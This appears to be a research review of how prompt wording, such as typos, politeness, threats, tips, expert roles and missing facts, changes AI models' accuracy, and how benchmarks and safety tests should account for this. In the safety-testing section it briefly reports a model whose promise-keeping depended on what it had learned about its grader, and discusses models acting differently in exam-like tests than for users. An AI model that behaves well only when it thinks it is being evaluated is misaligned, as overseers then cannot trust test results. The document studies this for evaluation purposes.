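Changing the gender did as much harm as the typos, though it doesn't make a writer look careless or the text harder to read. This test therefore gives no reason to think that the models responded to careless writing as such. The harm may have occurred because most of the cases came from a public collection of exam questions. If the models had learned some of these in training, any change would have made them harder to recognise. Gourabathina and colleagues cautiously conclude from their results as a whole that the models are brittle and that a particular change won't reliably make an answer better or worse.

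### How much of this is due to the writing?

Anthropic's old warning that Claude makes more mistakes when its users do is true of badly garbled prompts but exaggerated for ordinary ones. On knowledge questions, a low rate of typos lowered the scores of the strongest assistants in these tests by one or two points, and a severe rate lowered them by five or six. Typos do much more harm where a single wrong character can change an exact requirement. Faulty grammar alone has no consistent effect, and competent non-native English lowers scores by about a point on tasks with right answers. A prompt's vocabulary and organisation seem to affect how sophisticated the reply is more than whether it is correct, though the evidence comes from small models and AI judges.

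The information explanation best fits the largest losses, because they occurred where the altered prompt may have lost a term, a number or part of the request. The typo results also fit the idea that typos damage the input. At the severe typo rate on MMLU, GPT-5.2 lost about 6% of the answers it had got right with clean prompts, DeepSeek-V3.2 about 8%, Qwen2.5-7B 10% and Llama-3-8B 28%. If the typos had mattered mainly as evidence of a careless author, we might expect the more capable models to lose more, as the larger models did after buggy examples in the Codex experiment.

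If a base model treated a misspelled prompt as a careless author's writing, it would probably continue with more misspellings. The assistants tested in *Lost in Translation* gave somewhat worse answers to misspelled prompts, but made hardly any more spelling or grammar errors. Post-training may have removed the misspellings and left a subtler carelessness in the content, but the results can be explained without assuming this.

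Reusens and colleagues, however, found that the larger model in both the GPT and Claude families was more sensitive to the difference between native and non-native writing, as text prediction would lead us to expect. But the differences were only about a point, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Text prediction and adaptation could each make replies match the sophistication of prompts, and these experiments can't separate the two causes because they don't compare the assistants with base models.

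The tests also lag behind the assistants people use. GPT-5.2 is the newest commercial model in any of them and is no longer among the strongest, while the 2026 models in *Lost in Translation* are fairly small open ones. Among the four models that Liu and colleagues tested, typos in exam questions and school maths problems lowered the scores of the more capable models less, so they may affect today's best assistants even less on such tasks. The IFEval results give less reason to expect this for instructions that must be followed exactly.

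## Which changes to a prompt improve an assistant's answer?

Correcting a few typing errors in a prompt does little to improve the answers of today's assistants. Other changes, such as a polite phrase, an expert role or the promise of a tip, add no facts about the task. They should still help if good prompts work mainly as evidence that the model is continuing good text. But if good prompts work by telling the assistant what the user wants, only added information should help.

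### Is it better to be polite or rude?

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Respect LLMs?*, wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and checked the ranking with native speakers. They tested three assistants in each language on more than 5,000 exam questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in English at five of the levels, and includes results for the base version of Llama 2.

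| Politeness | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B, assistant | Llama 2 70B, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (most polite) | 60.0 | 75.8 | 55.1 | 54.7 |
| 6 | 58.0 | 78.6 | 52.2 | 54.8 |
| 4 | 57.9 | 79.1 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| 2 | 57.1 | 76.6 | 51.3 | 54.1 |
| 1 (rudest) | 51.9 | 76.5 | 28.4 | 51.2 |

GPT-3.5 scored eight points lower with the rudest prompt than with the most polite one, but GPT-4 showed no such trend. GPT-4's lowest score, 73.9%, came at level 3 and its highest at level 4. The other languages showed different patterns. In Japanese, GPT-3.5 did best at level 2 and worst at level 1, and in Chinese it did worse at both ends of the politeness scale than in the middle.

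The two versions of Llama 2 allow a rare comparison between a base model and the assistant made from it. If rude prompts lowered scores because rude text tends to come before poor text, the base model's score should fall at least as much as the assistant's. From the most polite prompt to the rudest, the base model's score fell by between three and four points, and the assistant's fell by 27. Text prediction may therefore explain a few points, but most of the assistant's loss must come from post-training, as Yin and colleagues also conclude.

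Refusals may account for much of the assistant's drop in score. In a separate test of bias, the assistant often refused to answer after the rudest prompt. A refusal counts as a wrong answer on an exam, though it doesn't mean the model knows less. The comparison with the base model is imperfect because the researchers had to reword the prompts for it.

Dobariya and Kumar (2025) found the opposite in *Mind Your Tone*. They gave 50 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o, with openings ranging from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "Hey gofer, figure this out." Accuracy rose at every step towards rudeness, from 80.8% to 84.8%.

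That gap is two questions out of 50. The researchers ran the questions ten times and their significance test compared the runs, so it can show that the difference recurs on these 50 questions, but not that it would appear on others.

### Why the results on tone conflict

Small changes in wording can greatly affect accuracy on a single question. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, a report from the Wharton business school, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o each question from a set of very hard science problems 100 times. Some prompts began "Please answer the following question" and others "I order you to answer the following question". Accuracy on a single question differed between the two wordings by as much as 60 percentage points, in either direction, but the differences balanced out over the whole set.

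In a small test, such effects can easily look like a trend when there is none. Suppose that a change of tone flips the answer to 12% of questions, and that each flip is as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. In a test of 50 questions, six answers flip. The net change in correct answers has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4 questions, which is 4.9 percentage points, so a gap of four points would not be unusual. With 5,700 questions, the standard deviation falls to about half a percentage point.

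By this estimate, neither GPT-3.5's eight-point loss in English nor GPT-4's five-point jump between two neighbouring levels of politeness is due to chance. But GPT-4's jump doesn't fit any trend. Yin and colleagues had only one prompt for each level, so something in the wording other than politeness probably caused the jump.

Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated their test on the original 50 questions in a longer paper, also called *Mind Your Tone*, and found that the advantage of rudeness had disappeared. GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts, 82.6% with very rude ones and 80.4% with neutral ones. They also tested four models with seven tones, from flattery to threats, on 570 questions from MMLU. Two months later, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) used the same questions and models with newly worded openings in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*. The table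 gives each model's lowest and highest averages and the tones that produced them.

| Model | Accuracy in the May paper, % | Accuracy in the July paper, % | Tokens per answer, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3 (threat) to 81.3 (neutral) | 87.8 (neutral) to 89.0 (rude) | 223 (rude) to 291 (flattery) |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.2 (threat) to 82.4 (neutral) | 86.2 (polite) to 87.0 (very rude) | 1,199 (rude) to 1,379 (very polite) |
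| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 (neutral) to 90.7 (threat) | 87.7 (rude) to 90.1 (neutral) | 725 (rude) to 942 (threat) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 (flattery) to 73.0 (polite) | 85.3 (rude) to 88.3 (neutral) | 1,222 (neutral) to 2,195 (polite) |

From May to July, a neutral tone went from best to worst for GPT-4o and from worst to best for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The large losses from threats on GPT-5-nano and from flattery on Flash Lite also disappeared. In July, the researchers told every model to reason step by step before answering, whereas the instruction they describe in the earlier paper asked for a single letter and no explanation. They had speculated that tone affects how much a model reasons. That would fit the smaller differences in July, when all the models reasoned at length, but the new openings could also be responsible.

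A larger experiment, *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025), found weak evidence that rudeness makes answers worse. It put 1,446 questions to three small or medium-sized assistants from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, usually by one or two points. The largest losses were about three points, on philosophy questions. Only four of the 54 differences between tones within individual subjects were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara, 2026) analysed 22,500 prompts and replies in three languages and found that the effect of politeness depends on the language and the model.

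Tone affects the length of an answer more than its accuracy. In November 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in the *Fortune* article *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* that tone could change how much text a model produces by up to 44.3%. Kumar told the magazine that rude and urgent prompts get shorter answers, while polite and flattering ones get longer ones. Companies pay for models by the token, so longer answers cost more.

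But the rude and polite openings differed in more than tone. The rude one included "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", and the polite one asked the model to evaluate the question "carefully". A polite request for a short answer might have saved just as much. The 44.3% figure comes from Flash Lite, whose answers were shortest after the neutral opening and 35% longer after the rude one. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that impolite prompts lengthened answers by about 14 tokens on average, and put the extra cost at less than a fiftieth of a cent per prompt.

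Few people write in the extreme tones used in these experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, classed 81.5% of users as blunt, 5.6% as polite and 0.9% as rude. Users have little reason to change their tone, whether they write short commands without "please" or prefer to be polite.

### Threats, tips and expert roles

Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, has said that models tend to do better when people threaten them. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested threats and tips on five models from OpenAI and Google. They asked each of 198 difficult science questions and 100 engineering questions 25 times with each prompt. The prompts included threats to kick a puppy and to report the model to the personnel department, and offers of a $1,000 tip and a $1 trillion tip.

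None of these reliably improved the answers. On the science questions, only 5 of 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant, and the differences were small. One prompt, a forwarded email that said the model would be shut down if it failed, made both Gemini models worse on the engineering questions because they discussed the email instead of answering. Another prompt, which described the model as an expert who needed money for its mother's cancer treatment, raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the engineering questions by almost ten points but had no comparable effect on the other models.

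Accuracy on individual questions again differed between prompts by up to 36 points. With 25 attempts per prompt, some of these differences could be due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, the difference in accuracy between two sets of 25 attempts has a standard deviation of 14 points.

Expert roles did not significantly improve factual answers in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023), although they are a more plausible signal than a bribe because expert text does contain better answers. The paper tested 162 roles, from lawyer and software engineer to mother and friend, on 2,410 factual questions, using nine open assistants with 3 to 72 billion parameters. None of the roles was significantly better than having no role, and some were worse. A role that matched the subject, such as a lawyer for a legal question, beat other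 roles by only about 0.4 percentage points.

Almost every question had some role that would have helped, and choosing the best one each time would have raised accuracy considerably. But with 162 roles tried on each multiple-choice question, at least one will nearly always produce the right answer by luck. When Zheng and colleagues trained programs to choose a role in advance, most did little better than a random choice.

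The same experiment is a small test of the input-damage explanation. If familiar wording is easier to process, roles that made the prompt more predictable to the model should have produced better answers. They did in two of the four model families, but in the other two they produced worse ones.

Expert roles may help more on open-ended tasks. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that every version of an expert role tested lowered accuracy on MMLU. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks, long descriptions of an expert improved scores in five of eight categories, including writing, role-play and extracting information from a text, but lowered them in coding, mathematics and the humanities. MT-Bench has only ten tasks in each category, so this pattern is suggestive at best.

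*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) ran the same tasks with and without roles that real users had assigned to assistants. It compared gains in expert depth with losses in reliability, such as unsupported specific details and failures to follow strict instructions. An assistant told to write as a veteran surveyor may mention more of what surveyors look for, but it may also invent a past job.

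These results are a problem for the idea that text prediction explains correctness in assistants. An expert label is the purest signal of good text that a user can add, but it doesn't make factual answers more accurate. This is less surprising if post-training has already made a knowledgeable answerer very probable, because the label then adds little. Text prediction isn't needed to explain the gains in writing either, because "You are a speechwriter" gives the assistant information about what kind of prose to produce.

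### What does added information do?

We don't need an experiment to show that adding some information to a prompt helps, because a model can't use a fact that the user leaves out. For example, if the user doesn't say whether the dough contained yeast, a model can't reliably diagnose a dense loaf, however the question is worded. It is less obvious how often an assistant can fill such gaps by itself.

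*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested whether models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. The researchers used 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, wrote prompts that stated only some of them, and automatically checked which ones the output met. Models often met unstated requirements, but inconsistently, and a model update was more likely to break an unstated requirement than a stated one.

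Stating every requirement in one prompt made the results worse, because the models had trouble following long and complex instructions, so users have to choose which requirements to state. As a made-up example, suppose a report has 20 requirements. Without being told, the model meets 17 of them 99% of the time each and the other three only half the time each. If these are independent, the chance that a report meets all 20 is $0.99^{17} \times 0.5^3$, or about 11%. Stating the three difficult ones might raise each to 95%, and the chance for the whole report to about 72%. If stating all 20 made the prompt so long that the model met each only 96% of the time, the chance would be 44%. A prompt that states only the requirements the model would otherwise often miss can therefore work better than one that states them all.

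Most people include too little detail in their prompts. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which annotators had full instructions and had to get the same result through a chat. They passed on all the details only 34% of the time. It also cites work on software-repair agents, which fixed more problems when they could get missing details from the user but struggled to recognise ambiguous requests.

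Even plain instructions about format can improve an assistant's answers. In the Wharton test of "please" and "I order", GPT-4o scored lower when the prompt left out the sentence specifying how to state the answer. Switching between the two phrases made no overall difference.

OpenAI advises users to explain the purpose of the task and to be specific, for instance by asking for a comma-separated list if they want one. It also suggests telling the model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. This instruction makes "I don't know" count as a success in those cases, although it adds no knowledge.

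Explicit requests control style much better than hints do, as Kou and colleagues found when they asked a model to reply in the user's dialect. It is therefore better to ask for a technical answer and say who will read it than to rely on technical vocabulary as a hint. Similarly, asking for paragraphs without bullet points is clearer than Anthropic's indirect method of removing formatting from the prompt.

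Examples are useful when the user can recognise the right style but can't describe it. But models copy an example's method and mistakes as well as its tone, so the example has to be correct. Two examples that differ in everything except the desired quality are safer than one.

### Repairing a prompt or a conversation

Many people ask a model to rewrite their prompt before they use it. *POaaS* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared light and heavy rewriting on two small Llama assistants, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The light method leaves a good prompt alone. Otherwise it corrects errors, rewords unclear sentences or adds up to three short facts, and it rejects any edit that changes the original too much. The three heavy methods search for better instructions over many rounds. The same small models did the rewriting in every case. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on three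 tests of reasoning and common sense.

| Method | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 63.7 | 70.1 |
| Minimal edits | 66.0 | 71.5 |
| EvoPrompt | 59.8 | 66.1 |
| OPRO | 57.5 | 63.5 |
| PromptWizard | 48.8 | 54.9 |

Heavy rewriting lowered scores far more than light editing raised them. On the hardest test, PromptWizard cut the smaller model's score from 42.2% to 10.4%. These methods often produce long, structured instructions that a small model can't follow well. The experiment limited answers to 512 tokens, which may also have penalised prompts that led to long answers. Shim and colleagues point out that the methods have worked well with large models, so the results don't show that a strong assistant would make a prompt worse by rewriting it.

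The light edits helped more when the prompts were damaged, recovering up to 7.4 percentage points after the researchers had deleted or replaced 5% to 15% of the words. Both the information and input-damage explanations predict this. The gain of one or two points on undamaged prompts is harder to interpret, because it is small for tests of 500 questions each and because some of the edits added facts.

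A model that rewrites a user's prompt has no access to details the user left out. If it expands "why my bread not rising??" into a full paragraph, the new prompt will still lack the kitchen's temperature or may include an invented one. The user can avoid this by asking the assistant which details it needs and then providing them.

Models can follow a wrong draft even after a warning, so it is reasonable to delete a bad answer or start a new conversation instead of trying to correct it. The evidence is indirect, because Cheng and colleagues compared prompts with and without a wrong draft and didn't study people who started again. A new conversation also loses the useful parts of the old one, so the user has to supply the facts and requirements again.

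### One request, improved in stages

Take a tenant who types "write a email to landlord boiler brocken". The obvious first step is to correct it:

> Write an email to my landlord. The boiler is broken.

The text-prediction and input-damage explanations both predict that correcting the errors will improve the answer. The information explanation predicts no change, because the meaning was already clear. There is good evidence that any gain will be small, since the errors are minor and don't obscure a number or keyword.

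The tenant might then add some encouragement:

> You are a world-class letter writer. This is very important to me.

Only text prediction clearly predicts an improvement. The evidence against one is strong for factual accuracy and much weaker for prose, where a role may make the email more eloquent. It may also make the assistant more willing to invent a detail, such as a legal deadline, so the tenant would do better to leave these sentences out and add the facts:

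> It stopped working on Monday, so we have no heating or hot water, and we have a six-month-old baby. I phoned Mr Hale on Tuesday. He promised to send an engineer on Wednesday, but nobody came.

The information explanation predicts a large gain here, and the case for it is very strong, because without these sentences the assistant has to leave blanks or make up a history. The text-prediction explanation also predicts a gain, because a detailed account suggests a competent writer, but the result would not show whether that contributed.

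The email also needs an aim and some limits:

> I want the boiler repaired by Friday, and I'd like to stay on good terms with him. Be firm but friendly, keep it under 120 words, and don't mention legal action.

Telling the assistant what the tenant wants in the email also helps by adding information, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. An assistant might guess that the email should be polite, but it could easily guess wrong about legal action. The tenant doesn't need to ask for a greeting or correct spelling, because any current assistant will supply them.

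If the draft doesn't sound like the tenant, the tenant can next paste in an earlier email to Mr Hale and ask for the same tone. The information explanation predicts that this will help, because the sample shows the assistant something hard to describe. The text-prediction explanation also predicts a gain if the sample is well written. The evidence that samples help is moderate and comes mostly from other tasks. The assistant may also copy the sample's faults or repeat its old complaint about the gutters.

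Finally, suppose the draft says that an engineer came on Wednesday and failed to fix the boiler. The tenant can point out the mistake, or delete the draft and send the full request again with the sentence "No engineer has visited." The two should work equally well if the information explanation is right, but deleting the draft should work better if the text-prediction explanation is right. The evidence supports deleting the draft with weaker models, but a plain correction will probably be enough with one of the best reasoning models.

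## How should models be tested if answers depend on the prompt?

The same assistant would write very different emails in response to the tenant's first message and the final version, so its score on a test would depend on which one the test used. Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to compare models, have the same problem because they usually put each question in one fixed wording. A score of 80% therefore describes a model with a particular prompt, and the same model might have scored 70% or 90% with another.

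### Best, average and actual performance

Let $s(m,p)$ be the share of tasks that model $m$ gets right with wording $p$. A test can measure three different quantities:

$$\text{best} = \max_p s(m,p) \qquad \text{average} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_p s(m,p) \qquad \text{actual} = \sum_p u(p)\, s(m,p)$$

Here $n$ is the number of reasonable wordings, and $u(p)$ is the share of real users who write in that way. In this invented example, two models answer the same questions in three wordings:

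| | Model A, % right | Model B, % right | Share of users, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full and orderly | 90 | 82 | 10 |
| Short command | 66 | 80 | 30 |
| Rambling message | 60 | 78 | 60 |
| Best | 90 | 82 | |
| Average | 72 | 80 | |
| Actual | 65 | 79 | |

A researcher who tests only the orderly wording will find Model A ahead by eight points, but Model B leads by at least 14 points with either of the other wordings.

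Claims about what a model can do should be based on its best score across prompts because, as Branwen argues, a failure may be the prompt's fault. This includes claims about dangerous abilities, since someone who wants help with a weapon can try hundreds of prompts and needs only one to work. The best score also matters for the Codex researchers' test for misalignment, which depends on whether the model could have given the better answer. The average score across prompts is fairer for comparing models when nobody knows how people will use them.

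Claims that a model is useful, or safe for ordinary users, need the actual score. For safety claims, rare failures also matter. If one conversation in 10,000 ends in dangerous medical advice, the score hardly changes, but ten million conversations a day would produce a thousand such cases.

The highest score among several prompts tends to overstate that prompt's true accuracy. Suppose that 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher tries each on a different set of 100 questions. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 79% on average. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the ranking of prompts changed considerably from one draw of 50 school maths problems to another, with rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.76 for three models. The rankings still differed substantially with 200 problems.

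A model's average score across prompts depends on which wordings the researcher considers reasonable. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses five versions of each multiple-choice question. One asks for only the letter of the right option, one just ends with "The answer is:", and another tells the model to think step by step. The last changes how much the model reasons as well as how the question is worded, so including it will affect the average.

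### How far do scores move?

Early measurements found that a prompt's layout alone could greatly change a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only features such as capital letters, spaces, punctuation and option numbering. They tried ten layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, was 76. When either this model or the 70-billion-parameter version led the other by at least two points with one layout, it trailed by at least two points with a different layout 14% of the time.

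A layout that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another. The text-prediction explanation doesn't easily explain this, because a layout that suggests a competent author should tend to help every model trained on similar text.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using about 5,000 rewordings of the instructions. In requests for a word without a certain letter, changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one model's accuracy by 28 points and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46. On a rhyming task, two models tied for first place at 74% when each had its best wording, but they averaged only 17% and 15% across wordings. The researchers recommend the best score for developers building a product around one fixed prompt, provided they check that prompt on new examples, and the average for companies publishing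 a new model.

Some of this variation came from the scoring. Many tests accept only an exact string of text, or compare the probabilities the model gives to the options without letting it write an answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models questions in 12 templates. When a program compared probabilities, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on one science test ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another AI model compared the written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

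More recent models' answers still vary with the prompt, even on tests where they only have to give a letter. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed prompts in ways that left the right answer the same. The table shows how many percentage points scores fell under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Typos, spacing, missing small words | Extra symbols around the prompt | Added roles, emotion or explanation | Paraphrase |
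|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, so a typical change does less harm. GPT-5 also ran with as little reasoning as its settings allowed, but in a further test of Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning in writing only reduced the average loss from three kinds of damage to the words from 2.8 points to 2.4. A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, though some of these were swaps between two models with almost equal scores.

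Strong models can also score almost the same under different prompts. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with no extra instructions, with an expert role, or with a fixed answer format. The leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, scored 97% to 99% each time. However, scores this high have little room to vary, so the result is weaker evidence about harder tasks.

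Prompt format can still have a large effect on a 2026 model. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on five legal classification tasks, using prompts that contained solved examples. GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored above 87% on every task. On one task, GPT-5.4's score rose to 93% with a simpler prompt that had no examples. Someone who saw only the original scores could easily conclude that GPT-5.4 couldn't do this kind of work.

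Scores on open-ended tasks also vary with the prompt. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of the creatures that models invent for another planet, using six versions of the request that vary words such as "imagine" and "creature". Claude Opus 5.5 beat Gemini 3.8 Flash by 4.26 to 3.20 with one version and lost by 4.50 to 5.07 with another. Gemini scored higher with three versions and Claude with two, but Claude had the higher average.

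### Stable averages, unstable answers

A model's average accuracy can stay the same across wordings while many of its individual answers change. Suppose that one model answers the same 80% of questions correctly whatever the wording, while another answers every question correctly in 80% of wordings. Both average 80%. Over five wordings, the first model answers 80% of the questions correctly every time. If the second model's mistakes are independent, it answers only $0.8^5$, or 33%, of the questions correctly every time, but it answers almost all of them correctly at least once.

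*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured all three shares for 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Rewording usually changed average accuracy by no more than five points. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 scored 76% with the original questions and 74% on average over all wordings, but its result varied with the wording on 21% of the questions.

Some of the rewordings may have changed the meaning. When people checked about 1,250 pairs of questions, agreement on whether both questions had the same meaning was between 92% and 98%. On school maths, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 94.0% to 89.7%, but its most common answer was still correct for 93.6% of the questions. A few faulty rewordings per question would produce that pattern.

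A right answer to only one wording may be luck, so counting every question a model gets right at least once can overstate what it knows. Giving the model several wordings at once provides better evidence. Lauriola, Campese and Moschitti (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Coherence of Large Language Models in Question Answering*, added five equivalent questions to each prompt. The extra questions contained no new facts, but they raised the share of right answers from 78% to 84% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and lowered it from 84% to 72% for Smaug-72b.

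A test that counts only right answers can show an improvement even when wrong answers rise by more. When Faghih and colleagues had models reword questions before answering them, GPT-3.5's share of right answers on a hard test of facts rose from 9% to 12%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 40% to 68% because it declined to answer far less often.

### What do members of the public get?

The gap between a model's test score and how well people do with its help can be much larger than the gaps between its scores with different prompt wordings. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations. Each person had to name the relevant conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever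 they normally would, mostly internet searches.

When the models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than people without a model. They were also no better than people without a model at choosing what to do.

People's prompts account for only part of this loss. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, so roughly a quarter of cases were lost before the user had to judge the answer. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of these. But about as many cases, or more, were lost because people left a relevant condition out of their own answer after the model had mentioned it, so users also need to be able to recognise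 a correct suggestion among the wrong ones.

An assistant can recover some of the missing information by asking for it. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini. In one version the user led the conversation, and in the others the assistant had to ask about symptoms first. Among people who later reported a diagnosis from a health professional, the versions that asked first were on average 27.6% more accurate at including that diagnosis in their suggestions. Whether these versions used a doctor's standard questions or chose their own made no significant difference.

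This fits the information explanation well, because the users weren't told to write better. But Breda and colleagues scored the assistant's list of diagnoses, not what people concluded from it. An interview may therefore not fix the second half of the problem that Bean and colleagues found. Both experiments also used models that are now old.

Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal benchmarks are a poor measure of how well models help people who represent themselves in court. Before a question enters such a benchmark, a legal expert has already selected the relevant facts and put them in order. A tenant facing eviction may leave out the date on a notice, include a long quarrel with a neighbour, and believe a popular myth about the law. Scores on expert-prepared questions are therefore an upper bound on how well a model would do with the tenant's question,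 and better legal reasoning could raise those scores without helping the tenant. Lou and Shin add that the gap between the two may grow, and cite a finding that training models to reason made them 24% worse at declining to answer when they should.

Their experiment is much weaker than the argument. It tested three small OpenAI models on 100 exam questions, adding typos as often as every second word or irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery. Accuracy generally fell and the models' ranking changed, but few litigants write like that. The argument is mainly about missing facts and mistaken beliefs, which the experiment did not test.

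### What can a safety test miss?

Companies also test whether a model is honest, refuses dangerous requests and corrects false beliefs. Researchers usually know what they want to ask, so a model can pass their tests and still give confused users bad answers. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

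Simulated users don't solve this problem. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patients, 61% of its answers named a relevant condition, far more than real people's did. The simulated patients' results on a particular medical situation were also unrelated to real people's results on it. A safety test therefore needs messages from real people, including those who don't know which facts matter.

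A tidy prompt with a fixed answer format can also suggest to a model that it is being tested. This matters if the model has learned to behave differently when its work will be graded. For example, whether the late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied kept its promise depended mainly on what it had learned about the grader. A model like that could look honest in an exam-like test and act differently for a user.

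Adding errors to test prompts by program may not help, because artificial errors can be as conspicuous as tidy writing. In Lou and Shin's experiment, GPT-4.1-nano began several answers with "Likely a typo", though the prompt asked only for the answer. That doesn't show that the model treated the prompt as a possible test, and Højmark and colleagues didn't vary the quality of the prompts. A direct check would compare how a model responds to real messages and to artificial ones that make the same requests.

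AI judges create a different problem, because they may mistake sophisticated style for correctness. For example, a model's code passed fewer tests when the model imitated the code that Cui and colleagues' judge had rated highest. Romanou and colleagues also mention earlier findings that AI judges prefer their own writing. They suggest that rewording by an AI model may do little harm partly because such text is easier for models to process. If so, a test with AI-written prompts and an AI judge would favour polished text in both the prompts and the answers.

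Language models used as judges also depend on their prompts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 judge prompts to see which features explained how well different models agreed when they scored the same items. The judge's role, the length of the instructions and the layout of the criteria explained this agreement no better than chance. Researchers therefore can't assume that more elaborate instructions will make a judge more reliable.

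Judges are more trustworthy when they are given the right answer. Hua and colleagues' judge only had to decide whether a reply matched the correct answer, and its decisions agreed closely with people's. In *Lost in Translation*, where the judge had to rate the overall quality of open-ended writing, agreement with people was only moderate.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could separate the explanations better than existing tests do if it changed each part of prompt quality independently and used both a base model and the assistant made from it. It would need new questions with definite answers, such as short programming tasks and practical calculations. Each question would appear in every combination of these versions:

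- Information: complete, or without one fact that narrows down the answer.
- Fluency: careful English, careless English with common mistakes, or correct but unfamiliar English. Numbers and technical terms would stay intact.
- Embedded errors: a solved example of an unrelated problem, with either a correct or a faulty solution.
- Stated user: no description, an expert or a beginner.

This makes $2 \times 3 \times 2 \times 3 = 36$ versions of each question. Both models should receive them in the same document format, with the answer as the natural next part, because otherwise the base model might do worse simply because it didn't attempt an answer. The assistant should also receive them as ordinary messages.

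The effects may be small, so the experiment needs many questions. If careless English changed whether the model answered correctly on 10% of questions, in either direction at random, the difference in accuracy would have a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points with 500 questions and 0.6 with 2,500. A true effect of two points would be hard to detect with only 500 questions.

A program should check the final answers, and count refusals and failures to attempt the task separately. Comparing the probabilities of fixed options would be a poor substitute. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that scores based on these probabilities depend on how the options are phrased, and reported signs of the same problem in base models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. Reading level, spelling, length and tone should have their own scores, so that a wrong answer is still marked wrong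 when it sounds learned.

The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Correctness | Style | Base model compared with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Falls when a fact is missing, but not with careless English or a faulty unrelated example | Changes if the description of the user makes their needs clearer | Similar when both attempt the task |
| Text prediction | Also falls with careless English and a faulty unrelated example | Follows the prompt's style, mistakes included | Larger effects in the base model |
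| Input damage | Falls with unfamiliar English, and with careless English if the mistakes are hard to process | Little change | Similar in both |
| Adaptation | Little change, unless training rewarded agreement or lower expectations of beginners | Follows the user's apparent level | Effects mainly in the assistant |
| Selection | No change | No change | No effect in either |

To test for selection, the researchers could also ask people to write prompts for both their own tasks and assigned ones. If good writers get better answers only on their own tasks, their choice of task is probably the reason.

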